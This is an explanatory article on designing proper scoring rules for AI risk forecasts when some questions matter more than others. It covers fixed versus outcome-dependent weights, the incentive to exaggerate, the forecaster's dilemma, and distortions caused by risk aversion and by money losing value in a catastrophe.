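# Scoring AI risk forecasts when some questions matter far more than others

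## What is a proper scoring rule, and how can the stakes of questions differ?

A probability forecast is a number for how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that a company releases some product by December. When the time is up, someone settles the question as yes or no, which forecasters call its resolution. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a grade. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed such a formula in 1950, and people now grade forecasts about politics, epidemics and AI the same way. They usually average the grades over a set of questions, so every question counts equally. That is odd for AI risk, where a few questions matter far more than the rest.

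The AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* goes through the results. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. "High" meant, roughly, that a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training in a relevant field to create one. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Another question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (median forecast $16 billion, result $30.4 billion). A third asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem (median forecast 2%, result about 0.6%).

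Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer yes-or-no versions of these questions. Their grade is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Result | Ann | Ann's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises its weapons-risk rating to high | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
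| The three companies' revenue passes $20 billion | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| More than 1% of Americans name technology as the top problem | No | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.25 |

Ben wins only because of the opinion poll question. Without it, Ann would win, 0.205 to 0.37. A biosecurity official who used this table to choose a forecaster would hire Ben, who gave the weapons result half as much chance as Ann did.

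The natural remedy is to give the weapons question more weight, but some ways of doing this give forecasters a reason to report forecasts they do not believe.

### Grading a probability so that honesty pays

Many sensible-looking formulas fail this test. The simplest one gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page from a large forecasting website, applies it to whether a fair die will land on six. The true probability is one in six, or about 17%. Someone who reports 17% can expect an average score of 0.72, but someone who reports 5% can expect 0.80, and the best report is 0%. The same is true of any event that a forecaster thinks is less likely than not, so under this formula everyone who believed the probability was 30% on the weapons question would have maximized their expected score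 by reporting 0%.

A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Say a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². So the expected score is

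q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects only how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. If Ben really believed 30%, he could expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30% and a worse score of 0.25 by reporting 10%.

The other widely used score is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast gets 0. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which peaks only at p = q, so the log score is also strictly proper. For the die example, Metaculus calculates average scores of −0.54 for a report of 5%, −0.45 for 17% and −0.51 for 30%.

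The log score is much harsher on confident mistakes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a one in ten thousand chance cannot enter that probability.

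### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. If higher scores are better, plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against their belief gives a convex (bowl-shaped) curve for every one of them. For example, the Brier score with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better, gives the curve −q(1 − q), where q is the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1. The curve is zero at both ends, where the forecaster is certain, and falls to −0.25 in the middle.

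The scores for a report of 40% can be read from the straight line that just touches the bowl from below at that point. The line's height at the right-hand edge of the graph, −0.36, is the score if the answer is yes, and its height at the left-hand edge, −0.16, is the score if the answer is no. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 40% has an expected score equal to the line's height at 70%, which is −0.30. Reporting 70% honestly would give an expected score of −0.21, the bowl's height at 70%. The bowl never falls below a line that touches it from underneath, so no false report can have a higher expected score than the honest one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces proper scoring with the same picture.

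This works for any convex curve, and apart from some technical exceptions there are no other proper rules. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. John McCarthy stated the result in 1956. According to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), he wrote that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve" and left out the proofs. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1971, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave a rigorous and much more general one.

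When stakes are unequal, a grader can choose where the bowl curves sharply and where it barely curves, and forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The choice changes the penalty for each dishonest or mistaken report.

### What a wrong number costs

Regret is the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting a probability other than the true one. On the graph it is the gap between the bowl and the line. For the Brier score, regret is (p − q)², as the proof above already showed. For the log score it is

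q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

a quantity that information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two can disagree badly about small probabilities:

| True probability | Report | Brier regret | Log regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 0.0020 | 0.0041 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.0020 | 0.0712 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.0049 | 0.0289 |

If a danger has a 5% chance of occurring, forecasting 0.5% adds the same expected penalty under the Brier score as forecasting 54.5% for a fair coin flip. Under the log score, the first error adds about seventeen times the expected penalty of the second. For the same 5% danger, a forecast of 0.5% also has a better expected score than a forecast of 12% under the Brier score, but a worse one under the log score.

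Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of questions. All proper rules put a perfect forecaster first, but no forecaster is perfect, so the grader has to pick a rule that suits the decision at hand.

### Honest reports, rankings and training

How much any of this matters depends on what the score is for. One purpose is to get people to report what they believe. Propriety concerns only expected scores, so it ensures honesty only from forecasters who care about nothing else. Many people also dislike risk. In the model of *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a payment of s is worth −e^(−θs) to the forecaster, where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. If θ = 1 and the payment is one minus the Brier score,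 someone who believes 5% does best to report about 10%, because the less extreme report raises the lowest possible payment. The paper works out which rules would be proper for such a person.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real forecasting contests rank people by score and reward only the top few, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate even when the underlying score is proper. A grading or prize scheme is incentive compatible, a broader term than proper, if honest reporting is each forecaster's best strategy under the whole scheme, including the prizes and the rules for who gets them.

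Another purpose of scoring is to rank forecasters, some of which may be statistical models that don't respond to incentives. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when all forecasters have answered the same questions, since a forecaster can otherwise look skilled because its questions were easy.

Developers also use scores to train AI systems. The forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) learns by trial and error, with the negative Brier score as the main part of its reward. In theory, any strictly proper rule should push a model towards the same honest answers, but in practice training is finite and the choice of rule affects the result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment that trained the same language model with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward, using the same data and number of steps. The model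 trained on the Brier score ended up with the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score ended up with the best log score.

### Three ways for stakes to be unequal

"This question matters more" can mean several things, and they call for different tools.

Differing stakes can mean that one question matters more than another, as the weapons question matters more than the poll. To account for this, the grader multiplies each question's score by a question weight, a positive number fixed before anyone forecasts. Metaculus already weights some tournament questions, though typically because they overlap heavily with others in the same tournament, not because of their importance.

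Weighting all questions equally also favors some over others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with fifty questions that are coin flips and fifty about rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster who states those base rates can expect an average Brier score of about 0.149. Perfect foresight on all fifty rare events would improve that score only to 0.125, while perfect foresight on the fifty coin flips would improve it to 0.024.

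In AI risk, people often care most about the rare events. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published a list of predictions for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It includes the same poll on America's most important problem and a 0.5% chance that AI systems escape human control permanently. If no such escape happens, a forecaster who said 5% will score only about 0.0025 worse than Cotra on that question's Brier score.

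Unequal stakes can also mean that, on a single question, one kind of error is worse than the other. A government that relaxes because of a low forecast and then faces an AI-assisted weapon loses far more than one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. A question weight can't account for this difference, because multiplying the score by ten raises the penalties for a missed danger and a false alarm by the same factor. A threshold weight can, by reshaping the convex curve to set how much mistakes count at each probability where a decision-maker might act. This is safer than raising the penalty only if the event happens, because such an outcome-dependent weight moves the best report away from the honest one.

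Finally, when a question asks for a date or an amount, one part of the range can matter more than the rest. Cotra's list includes a forecast of the longest programming task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete about half the time. The median forecast is 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once the figure passes 40 hours. Its safety team needs an accurate probability of passing 40, but has little use for precision between 5 and 6. The usual score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off with equal weight, so it penalizes an error in the probability of passing 5 hours as much as the same error at 40.

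## When can some questions count for more without changing the honest answer?

A grader who cares ten times as much about the weapons question as about the opinion poll can give it a question weight of ten. If the grader fixes the weights in advance, forecasters still get their best expected total by reporting what they believe on every question.

### Why fixed weights are safe

Suppose a forecaster answers n questions. On question i they believe the probability is qᵢ and report pᵢ, and the grader has already chosen a positive weight wᵢ. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected weighted total is

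w₁[(p₁ − q₁)² + q₁(1 − q₁)] + … + wₙ[(pₙ − qₙ)² + qₙ(1 − qₙ)].

As with a single question, the forecaster controls only the squared gaps, which are smallest when every report is honest. Multiplying a squared gap by ten doesn't change which report makes it smallest. The same argument works for any proper rule, because each term in the sum involves only one report. It also works when the outcomes are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is still the sum of the expected values.

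Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which report is best, so Waghmare and Ziegel call the original and resulting rules equivalent. Graders can also combine different rules. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that a weighted average of two proper rules is proper if the weights depend on neither the prediction nor the outcome. The average is strictly proper if at least one rule with a positive weight is strictly proper. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) adds that higher scores must be better under both rules, or lower scores better under both.

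A larger weight increases the regret from a false report. If Ben believes the probability is 30% but reports 10%, his regret is 0.04 at a weight of 1 and 0.4 at a weight of 10.

The term "weighted" can be misleading in this field. In *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2012), it describes a rule that measures forecasts against a chosen baseline distribution, such as market prices, and does not mean that some questions matter more.

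### What may set a weight

A weight can depend on anything public when the question opens: the subject, the harm at stake, the deadline, or how much experts disagreed at the time. A grader could give a weight of 20 to every question about biological weapons and 1 to every question about revenue. (Choosing those numbers well is a separate problem.)

A weight can also depend on a random draw, even one made after the forecasts are in. Suppose resolving a question takes days of expert work, so the grader resolves only a random tenth of the questions. Every question then has an expected weight of 0.1, and honesty is still best. The grader can multiply the scores of the selected questions by ten to restore the original expected weights, though this makes the total noisier. The draw has to be unrelated to both the reports and the outcomes, so the grader can't select the questions that ended up in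 the news.

A question's weight must not depend on the forecaster's report or on the outcome. If a grader multiplies each Brier score by the stated probability, to give more weight to questions where the forecaster sees more danger, a report of 0% has zero weight and gets a perfect score whatever happens. If the grader instead doubles the penalty when the event happens, someone who believes the probability is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting about 46%.

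### Payment and influence

The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. Paying them in proportion to their score ensures this only if they don't mind risk. The risk-averse forecaster in the previous section believed 5% but reported about 10%.

Heavier weights make this distortion worse. In the model of *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, multiplying the payment by ten has the same effect on the forecaster's choice as multiplying their dislike of risk by ten. The same forecaster would report about 38% if the question carried ten times as much money. The most important questions would get the most distorted answers. The effect is probably minor with small prizes, but a grader who attaches a lot of money to a heavily weighted question should worry about it.

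One remedy is to have the score determine the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who would rather win than lose wants the highest chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that this method still assumes the forecaster values the prize equally whichever way the question resolves, which is hard to believe if the question is about a catastrophe. Researchers also disagree about whether people respond to such lotteries as the theory assumes.

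The proof also assumes that a report on one question doesn't influence any other question. Suppose a grader opens a follow-up question about AI-designed pathogens only if the average forecast on the weapons question exceeds 20%. A forecaster who knows a lot about pathogens has a reason to push the average up. Reporting 20% instead of an honest 10% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01, and a good result on a heavily weighted follow-up could easily make up for that.

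### One heavy question can drown out the rest

Weights don't change the honest answer, but they can change who wins. In the earlier table, Ben beat Ann because of the opinion poll. Ann wins if the weapons question has a weight above about 1.45.

They also make the result noisier. Suppose the scores on different questions are independent and each has variance σ². The variance of their weighted average is

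σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)².

A plain average over n questions has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions, the number of equally weighted questions that would give as steady an average:

effective number = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The table shows what happens to a set of 100 questions when the grader raises the weight of one and keeps the other 99 at 1.

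| Weight of the heavy question | Its share of the total weight | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 5% | 87 |
| 10 | 9% | 60 |
| 30 | 23% | 17 |
| 100 | 50% | 3.9 |

If one of 100 resolved questions has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weighted average is about as steady as an average of four equally weighted questions. Adding more light questions barely helps if the heavy one keeps its share of the total weight. A question with share s caps the effective number of questions at 1/s², so a question with half the weight limits it to four.

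This matters a great deal when choosing between forecasters. Suppose the true chance on the weapons question was 30%, as Ben said, and Ben also beat Ann by an average of 0.1 on each of 99 other questions, which is a large margin. With a weight of 100 on the weapons question, Ann still wins overall whenever the event happens, because she gains 33 points on that question and loses 9.9 on the others. So the grader would pick the worse forecaster 30% of the time, although both had every reason to be honest.

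Spreading the importance over several questions is much better. If ten questions have a weight of 10 each and another 90 have a weight of 1, the ten have a little over half the total weight, and the effective number of questions is 33. But that assumes the scores are independent. If the scores on the ten heavy questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the effective number falls to about 6.5. Scores on ten questions about the same company's weapons evaluations could easily be that correlated.

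The formula also assumes that all scores are equally variable, which is only roughly true. An honest forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while an honest forecast of 5% usually gets 0.0025 and occasionally gets 0.9025. The effective number therefore works best as a quick warning that a few questions dominate the total.

### Paying for research

A larger weight also gives forecasters a reason to work harder on a question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* studies this with a coin whose chance of landing heads, p, is unknown. An expert will have to forecast one flip tomorrow, and today can make practice flips at a cost of c each. After n practice flips, another one improves the expected Brier score by roughly p(1 − p)/n². With a weight of w on the question, the expert keeps going until w times this gain falls below c, which happens at about

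n = √(w × p(1 − p) / c).

If the coin is fair and the expert loses 0.0001 points per flip, the expert flips about 50 times when the question has a weight of 1, and the typical error is 7 percentage points. At a weight of 100, the expert flips about 500 times and the typical error is about 2 points. The number of flips grows with the square root of the weight, but the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the weight, so halving the error takes 16 times the weight.

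Forecasters often have a fixed number of hours to divide among questions instead. Suppose 100 questions are equally hard to research, and one has a weight of 100 while the rest have a weight of 1. By the same arithmetic, forecasters do best by dividing their time in proportion to the square root of each question's weight. The heavy question then accounts for about half the total weight but gets only about 9% of the research time, compared with 1% if all the weights were equal.

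In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper scoring rule that most increases a forecaster's expected score for doing research. They keep every score between 0 and 1 because, without a limit, a grader could always strengthen the incentive by multiplying the scores. For a single question, the expected score under the best rule, plotted against the forecaster's probability, is a V with its lowest point at the probability they would give without research. If that probability is 50%, the forecaster scores 1 for being on the right side of 50% and 0 for being on the wrong side. Reports of 51% and 99% get the same score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this and barely weakens the incentive to do research.

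Adding up separate scores for many questions can be a poor way to motivate forecasters. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 fifty-fifty questions, and one all-or-nothing research effort gives a 1% chance of learning the answer to each. If the grader averages 100 of these V-shaped scores, the research raises the forecaster's expected overall score by 0.005. If the grader counts only the question on which the forecaster expects to score best, the gain is about 0.32. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from scoring questions separately grows in proportion to the number of questions. A well-chosen rule that counts only the forecaster's best question always provides at least an eighth of the greatest possible incentive.

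This would be a strange way to grade AI risk forecasts, because someone with inside knowledge of the opinion poll would be graded only on the poll and not on their weapons forecast. The result is more useful as a warning that weighting questions is an inefficient way to encourage effort.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) models a forecaster who decides separately whether to research each question. Each question starts at fifty-fifty, and research on it costs c and reveals the answer with probability r. The cheapest way to motivate the research is to pay 2c/r for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and c/r for admitting ignorance. Guessing then earns no more on average than admitting ignorance, and research raises the average payment by just enough to cover its cost. The formula doesn't include the question's importance. If a week's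 work has a 10% chance of settling the weapons question and a 50% chance of settling an equally costly revenue question, the weapons question needs a maximum payment five times as large, even if the two matter equally.

Because the total payment is limited, the grader must choose which questions are worth paying for. Hartline and colleagues prove that finding the best scheme is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that the better of two simple schemes always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value, a guarantee that is mainly of theoretical interest. One scheme adds up separate scores and caps the total at the limit. This must be done carefully, because the cap can make the total improper even when every separate score is proper. The other scheme gives full marks to a forecaster who gets enough answers right and none wrong.

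### Weights in real tournaments

Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, each multiplied by the question's weight. A Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score on a question and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. A forecaster's own report has no effect on the other log scores, so subtracting them leaves the best report unchanged. The site displays any weight other than 1 beside the question and counts unanswered questions as zero. Prizes depend on the square of the total, so they are not proportional to score.

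Metaculus typically uses these weights for questions that overlap heavily, which makes statistical sense. If ten questions all depend on the same product launch, they provide little more evidence of skill than one, and a weight of 0.1 on each makes them count as one. An organizer could also use the weights to mark importance, but that would usually add noise to the scores rather than reduce it.

Metaculus also averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open, in effect treating every day as a separate question. It warns that each day's weight must "be decided in advance", so if a question resolves early, Metaculus gives the remaining days a score of zero and keeps them in the average.

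In the US intelligence community's ACE forecasting tournament, the weight of a day's forecast could depend on the outcome. Competitors updated their forecasts daily, and the organizers averaged the Brier scores over the days each question was open and then over questions. Every question counted equally, so a day on a short question counted for more than a day on a long one. Some questions closed as soon as the event happened, so each day counted for more if the event happened early. Suppose a question can run for 100 days, and a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event happens on day 10 and no chance that it happens later. Each of the first ten days counts for a tenth of the question's score if the event happens and a hundredth if it doesn't. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 53% on those days instead of 10%.

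Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, used ACE data to show how to break a weighted Brier score into parts. They compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions that were open for an average of 118 days, with 8,968 daily forecasts from each system. Their formula is

weighted Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

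Uncertainty is the score of someone who always reports the base rate, and it is the same for every system. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate what happened from what didn't, so higher is better. The scores below add up squared errors over all possible answers to a question, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice the usual Brier score.

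| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Miscalibration | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Discrimination | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.553 |
| Weighted Brier score | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.351 |

System 2 had the best score. System 1 came last because its probabilities were badly calibrated, although it was slightly better than System 2 at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If its probabilities could be made as well calibrated as System 4's without losing any of that ability, System 1 would score about 0.30 and win. Merkle and Hartman give 90% intervals for the differences between Systems 2 and 3, but these come from repeatedly shuffling the order of the answer options, so they don't show whether System 2 would win again on 76 new questions.

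The method works for any set of weights, including weights for importance, but a very heavy question can make the calibration figure meaningless. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten events and four of them happen, which is a respectable result. If one of those four is the weapons question, with a weight of 100 while the others each have a weight of 1, the weighted frequency is 94%, and the forecaster looks badly miscalibrated because of a single event.

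## Which weights reward a forecaster for misreporting?

A grader who fears missed dangers more than false alarms might multiply a forecaster's Brier score by ten if the event happens and leave it unchanged if it doesn't. This outcome-dependent weight gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the danger.

### How far the best report moves

Suppose the grader multiplies the score by w₁ if the answer is yes and by w₀ if it is no. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of

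w₁q(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − q)p².

As p rises, the first term falls at a rate of 2w₁q(1 − p) and the second rises at a rate of 2w₀(1 − q)p. The expected score is best where these rates are equal, at

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

If the forecaster believes 2% and the weights are 10 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, the best report is 0.2/1.18, or about 17%. Its expected score is 0.166, compared with 0.192 for an honest 2% (lower is better).

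In terms of odds, the best report is the forecaster's odds of a yes multiplied by w₁/w₀. If a yes carries ten times the weight of a no, a forecaster who believes 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, does best to report odds of 10 to 49. This holds for every strictly proper rule, because the weighted expected score is a constant times the ordinary expected score of someone who believes the shifted probability, and that person does best to report it.

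| Belief | Best report if a yes counts double | If it counts 10 times | If it counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The weights are also misleading for a grader who only wants to rank statistical models. If a type of event happens 2% of the time, a model that always predicts 17% will tend to score better than one that always predicts 2%.

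### Can the grader undo the distortion?

In principle, yes. Solving the formula for the belief gives

q = w₀p / (w₀p + w₁(1 − p)),

which turns a report of 17% back into 2%. But this works only if every forecaster knows the weights and responds to them exactly. If an honest forecaster ignores the weights and reports 2%, the grader will "correct" it to 0.2%. Someone who believes 2% but thinks a yes counts only five times as much will report about 9%, and the grader will turn that into 1%. The grader has no way of telling these people apart. An official who sees the published 17% and doesn't know about the weights will also get a badly inflated idea of the danger.

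It is safer for the grader to do the conversion before scoring. Forecasters report their real 2%, and the grader turns it into 17% and applies the outcome-dependent weights to the score of that converted number. An honest report then produces the converted number that scores best. *Weighted scoring rules*, a guide to the scoringrules software package for grading forecasts, explains that this works with any proper scoring rule.

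The conversion fails if the grader gives a "no" outcome zero weight, because it then turns every report above 0% into 100% and everyone gets a perfect score. Something similar happens with forecasts of amounts. Suppose a grader counts only the cases in which an AI model's longest programming task exceeds 40 hours. One forecaster gave this a 1% chance and another gave it 90%, but they agreed on how far past 40 the figure would go if it exceeded 40. They get the same score, because the conversion removes their disagreement about whether the figure would pass 40. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends such scores only if every outcome has some weight or the events of interest aren't rare. A grader can add a separate proper score for whether the figure passes 40, but according to scoringrules, the two scores may not be on compatible scales.

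### The forecaster's dilemma

The same distortion affects forecasts with several possible outcomes. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed in 2011 that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of no major AI incident next year, a 9% chance of a serious one and a 1% chance of a catastrophe. If the weights are 1, 10 and 100, the best report is 32%, 32% and 36%, which lists the catastrophe as the most likely outcome.

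Experts, too, have designed weighted tests that forecasters could game. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proposed their own method in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* partly in response to one such test, which other researchers had recently developed.

At the limit, a grader scores only the forecasts where an extreme event happened. Every other outcome has a weight of zero, so the report that scores best gives those outcomes no probability. On a yes-or-no question, that means reporting a 100% chance of the event. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, writing that under such grading "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

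They demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part, which accounts for the rest. Both parts follow bell curves, and the outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and how widely the rest varies.
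- The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution, and so gives the same forecast every time.
- The extremist knows everything the perfect forecaster knows, but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast.

The table shows their average scores over all outcomes and over the largest 5%. Squared error depends only on the centre of each forecast, while CRPS depends on the whole distribution. Lower scores are better for both.

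| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist comes last by a wide margin when the grader scores all outcomes, but first when the grader scores only the largest 5%. These large outcomes average about 2.06, mostly because the unpredictable part happened to be high. The perfect forecaster's central forecasts for them average 0.69, about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average 3.19, about 1.1 too high. Nobody could have made better forecasts in advance than the perfect forecaster, but the grader has picked out the cases in which luck made those forecasts look bad.

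Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist loses even on the largest outcomes if the predictable part is big enough. Under squared error, the extremist wins only if the unpredictable part accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. But a forecaster who exaggerates less, adding 0.5 instead of 2.5, beats the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes whenever the unpredictable part exceeds about 12%. This kind of grading could therefore still reward exaggeration even if AI risk became somewhat easier to predict.

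To avoid rewarding misreporting, a score can keep every case and change which outcomes it emphasizes. Lerch and colleagues also graded the three forecasters with a CRPS that counts only cut-offs above 1.64, the level that the largest 5% exceed, but includes all 10,000 outcomes. The perfect forecaster came first with 0.018, and the extremist came last with 0.575. For forecasts that consist of a single number, they saw "no obvious way" to emphasize extremes safely. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides one by splitting a sound score into parts that emphasize different ranges of outcomes and calculating each part over all the events.

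Researchers disagree about how much such emphasis helps identify the better forecaster. The unconditional forecaster scored 0.019 on the weighted CRPS, almost the same as the perfect one, although the ordinary CRPS separated them clearly. Lerch and colleagues also compared a correct forecast with one that overstated the probability of extremes, and the ordinary log score often detected the difference better than the weighted scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful if the grader cares about only one range, since a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. Someone who needs only disaster warnings might reasonably accept the weaker test.

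### The same mistake in ordinary practice

Journalists often judge forecasts only for events that happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, they celebrated the economists who had predicted it, under headlines such as the Guardian's "He told us so". Lerch and colleagues also describe the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Such trials give seismologists a reason to warn too often.

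A review of AI forecasts could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose forecasters answered 100 questions about possible AI incidents, each with a 5% chance of happening, and five happened. A safety institute then scores the forecasters on only those five. Someone who honestly said 5% every time has an average Brier score of 0.90, while an alarmist who always said 60% has 0.16, so the institute would hire the alarmist. Over all 100 questions, the honest forecaster does better, with 0.05 to the alarmist's 0.35.

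Organizers can also create an outcome-dependent weight by accident, for example by starting with equal weights and then raising a question's weight because the event turned out to matter. Even the possibility of such a change gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose they see a 50% chance that the organizer will raise the weight from 1 to 10 after a yes, and no chance of a raise after a no. The expected weight is then 5.5 after a yes and 1 after a no, so someone who believes the probability of a yes is 2% does best to report about 10%. An organizer who learns that a question matters more than expected can safely raise its weight for future forecasts, as long as earlier ones keep their old weight.

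The problem is harder to spot when questions can be cancelled. For example, a question might ask whether a company's tests will find that its new model can help build a weapon, and the organizer might cancel it if the company publishes nothing. A forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a dangerous result, and expects the company to publish 90% of the time if the result is dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. The question is then three times as likely to be scored if the result is dangerous, so the forecaster's best report is 25%. That is the chance of a dangerous result if the company publishes, not the overall chance. If companies tend to publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, the best report is too low instead. Questions about dates can have a similar problem if they close early when the event happens, and benchmarks can too if their builders pick questions after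 seeing the answers.

Some graders want to give more weight to confident forecasts, but this can reward either extreme caution or extreme overconfidence, depending on how they write the score. Suppose the weight is the probability a forecaster gives to the likelier answer, so a report of either 80% or 20% has a weight of 0.8. If the grader multiplies the Brier score by this weight, confidence increases the penalties, and anyone who believes a probability between 25% and 75% does best to report 50%. If the grader instead multiplies a reward, defined as one minus the Brier score, confidence increases the rewards. Someone who believes 60% then does best to report 94%, and anyone above about 67% does best to report 100%.

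Sorting forecasts by their stated probability is fine for other purposes. Lerch and colleagues recommend it for checking calibration.

### Payments that lose value in a catastrophe

Even a proper rule with fixed weights can reward misreporting if money would be worth less after the event. Suppose a risk-neutral forecaster earns more for a better Brier score but expects money to be worth only a fifth as much after a catastrophe. This has the same effect as setting w₁ to 0.2 and w₀ to 1. If the forecaster believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the best report is 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If money would be worth nothing because nobody would be alive to pay or spend it, the best report is 0%, even for someone who believes the chance is 90%.

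The distortion can also go the other way. A smaller disaster might leave the forecaster alive but poor, so that money is worth three times as much to them. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% then does best by reporting 25%. Paying forecasters with a chance of a fixed prize doesn't avoid either distortion.

Prediction markets have this problem too. The online post *futarchy xrisks and near misses* points out that traders who greatly overestimate the risk of an existential catastrophe gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. It mentions economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges. The tickets would be valuable in a disaster that some people survive, but trading them wouldn't help with forecasts of complete extinction.

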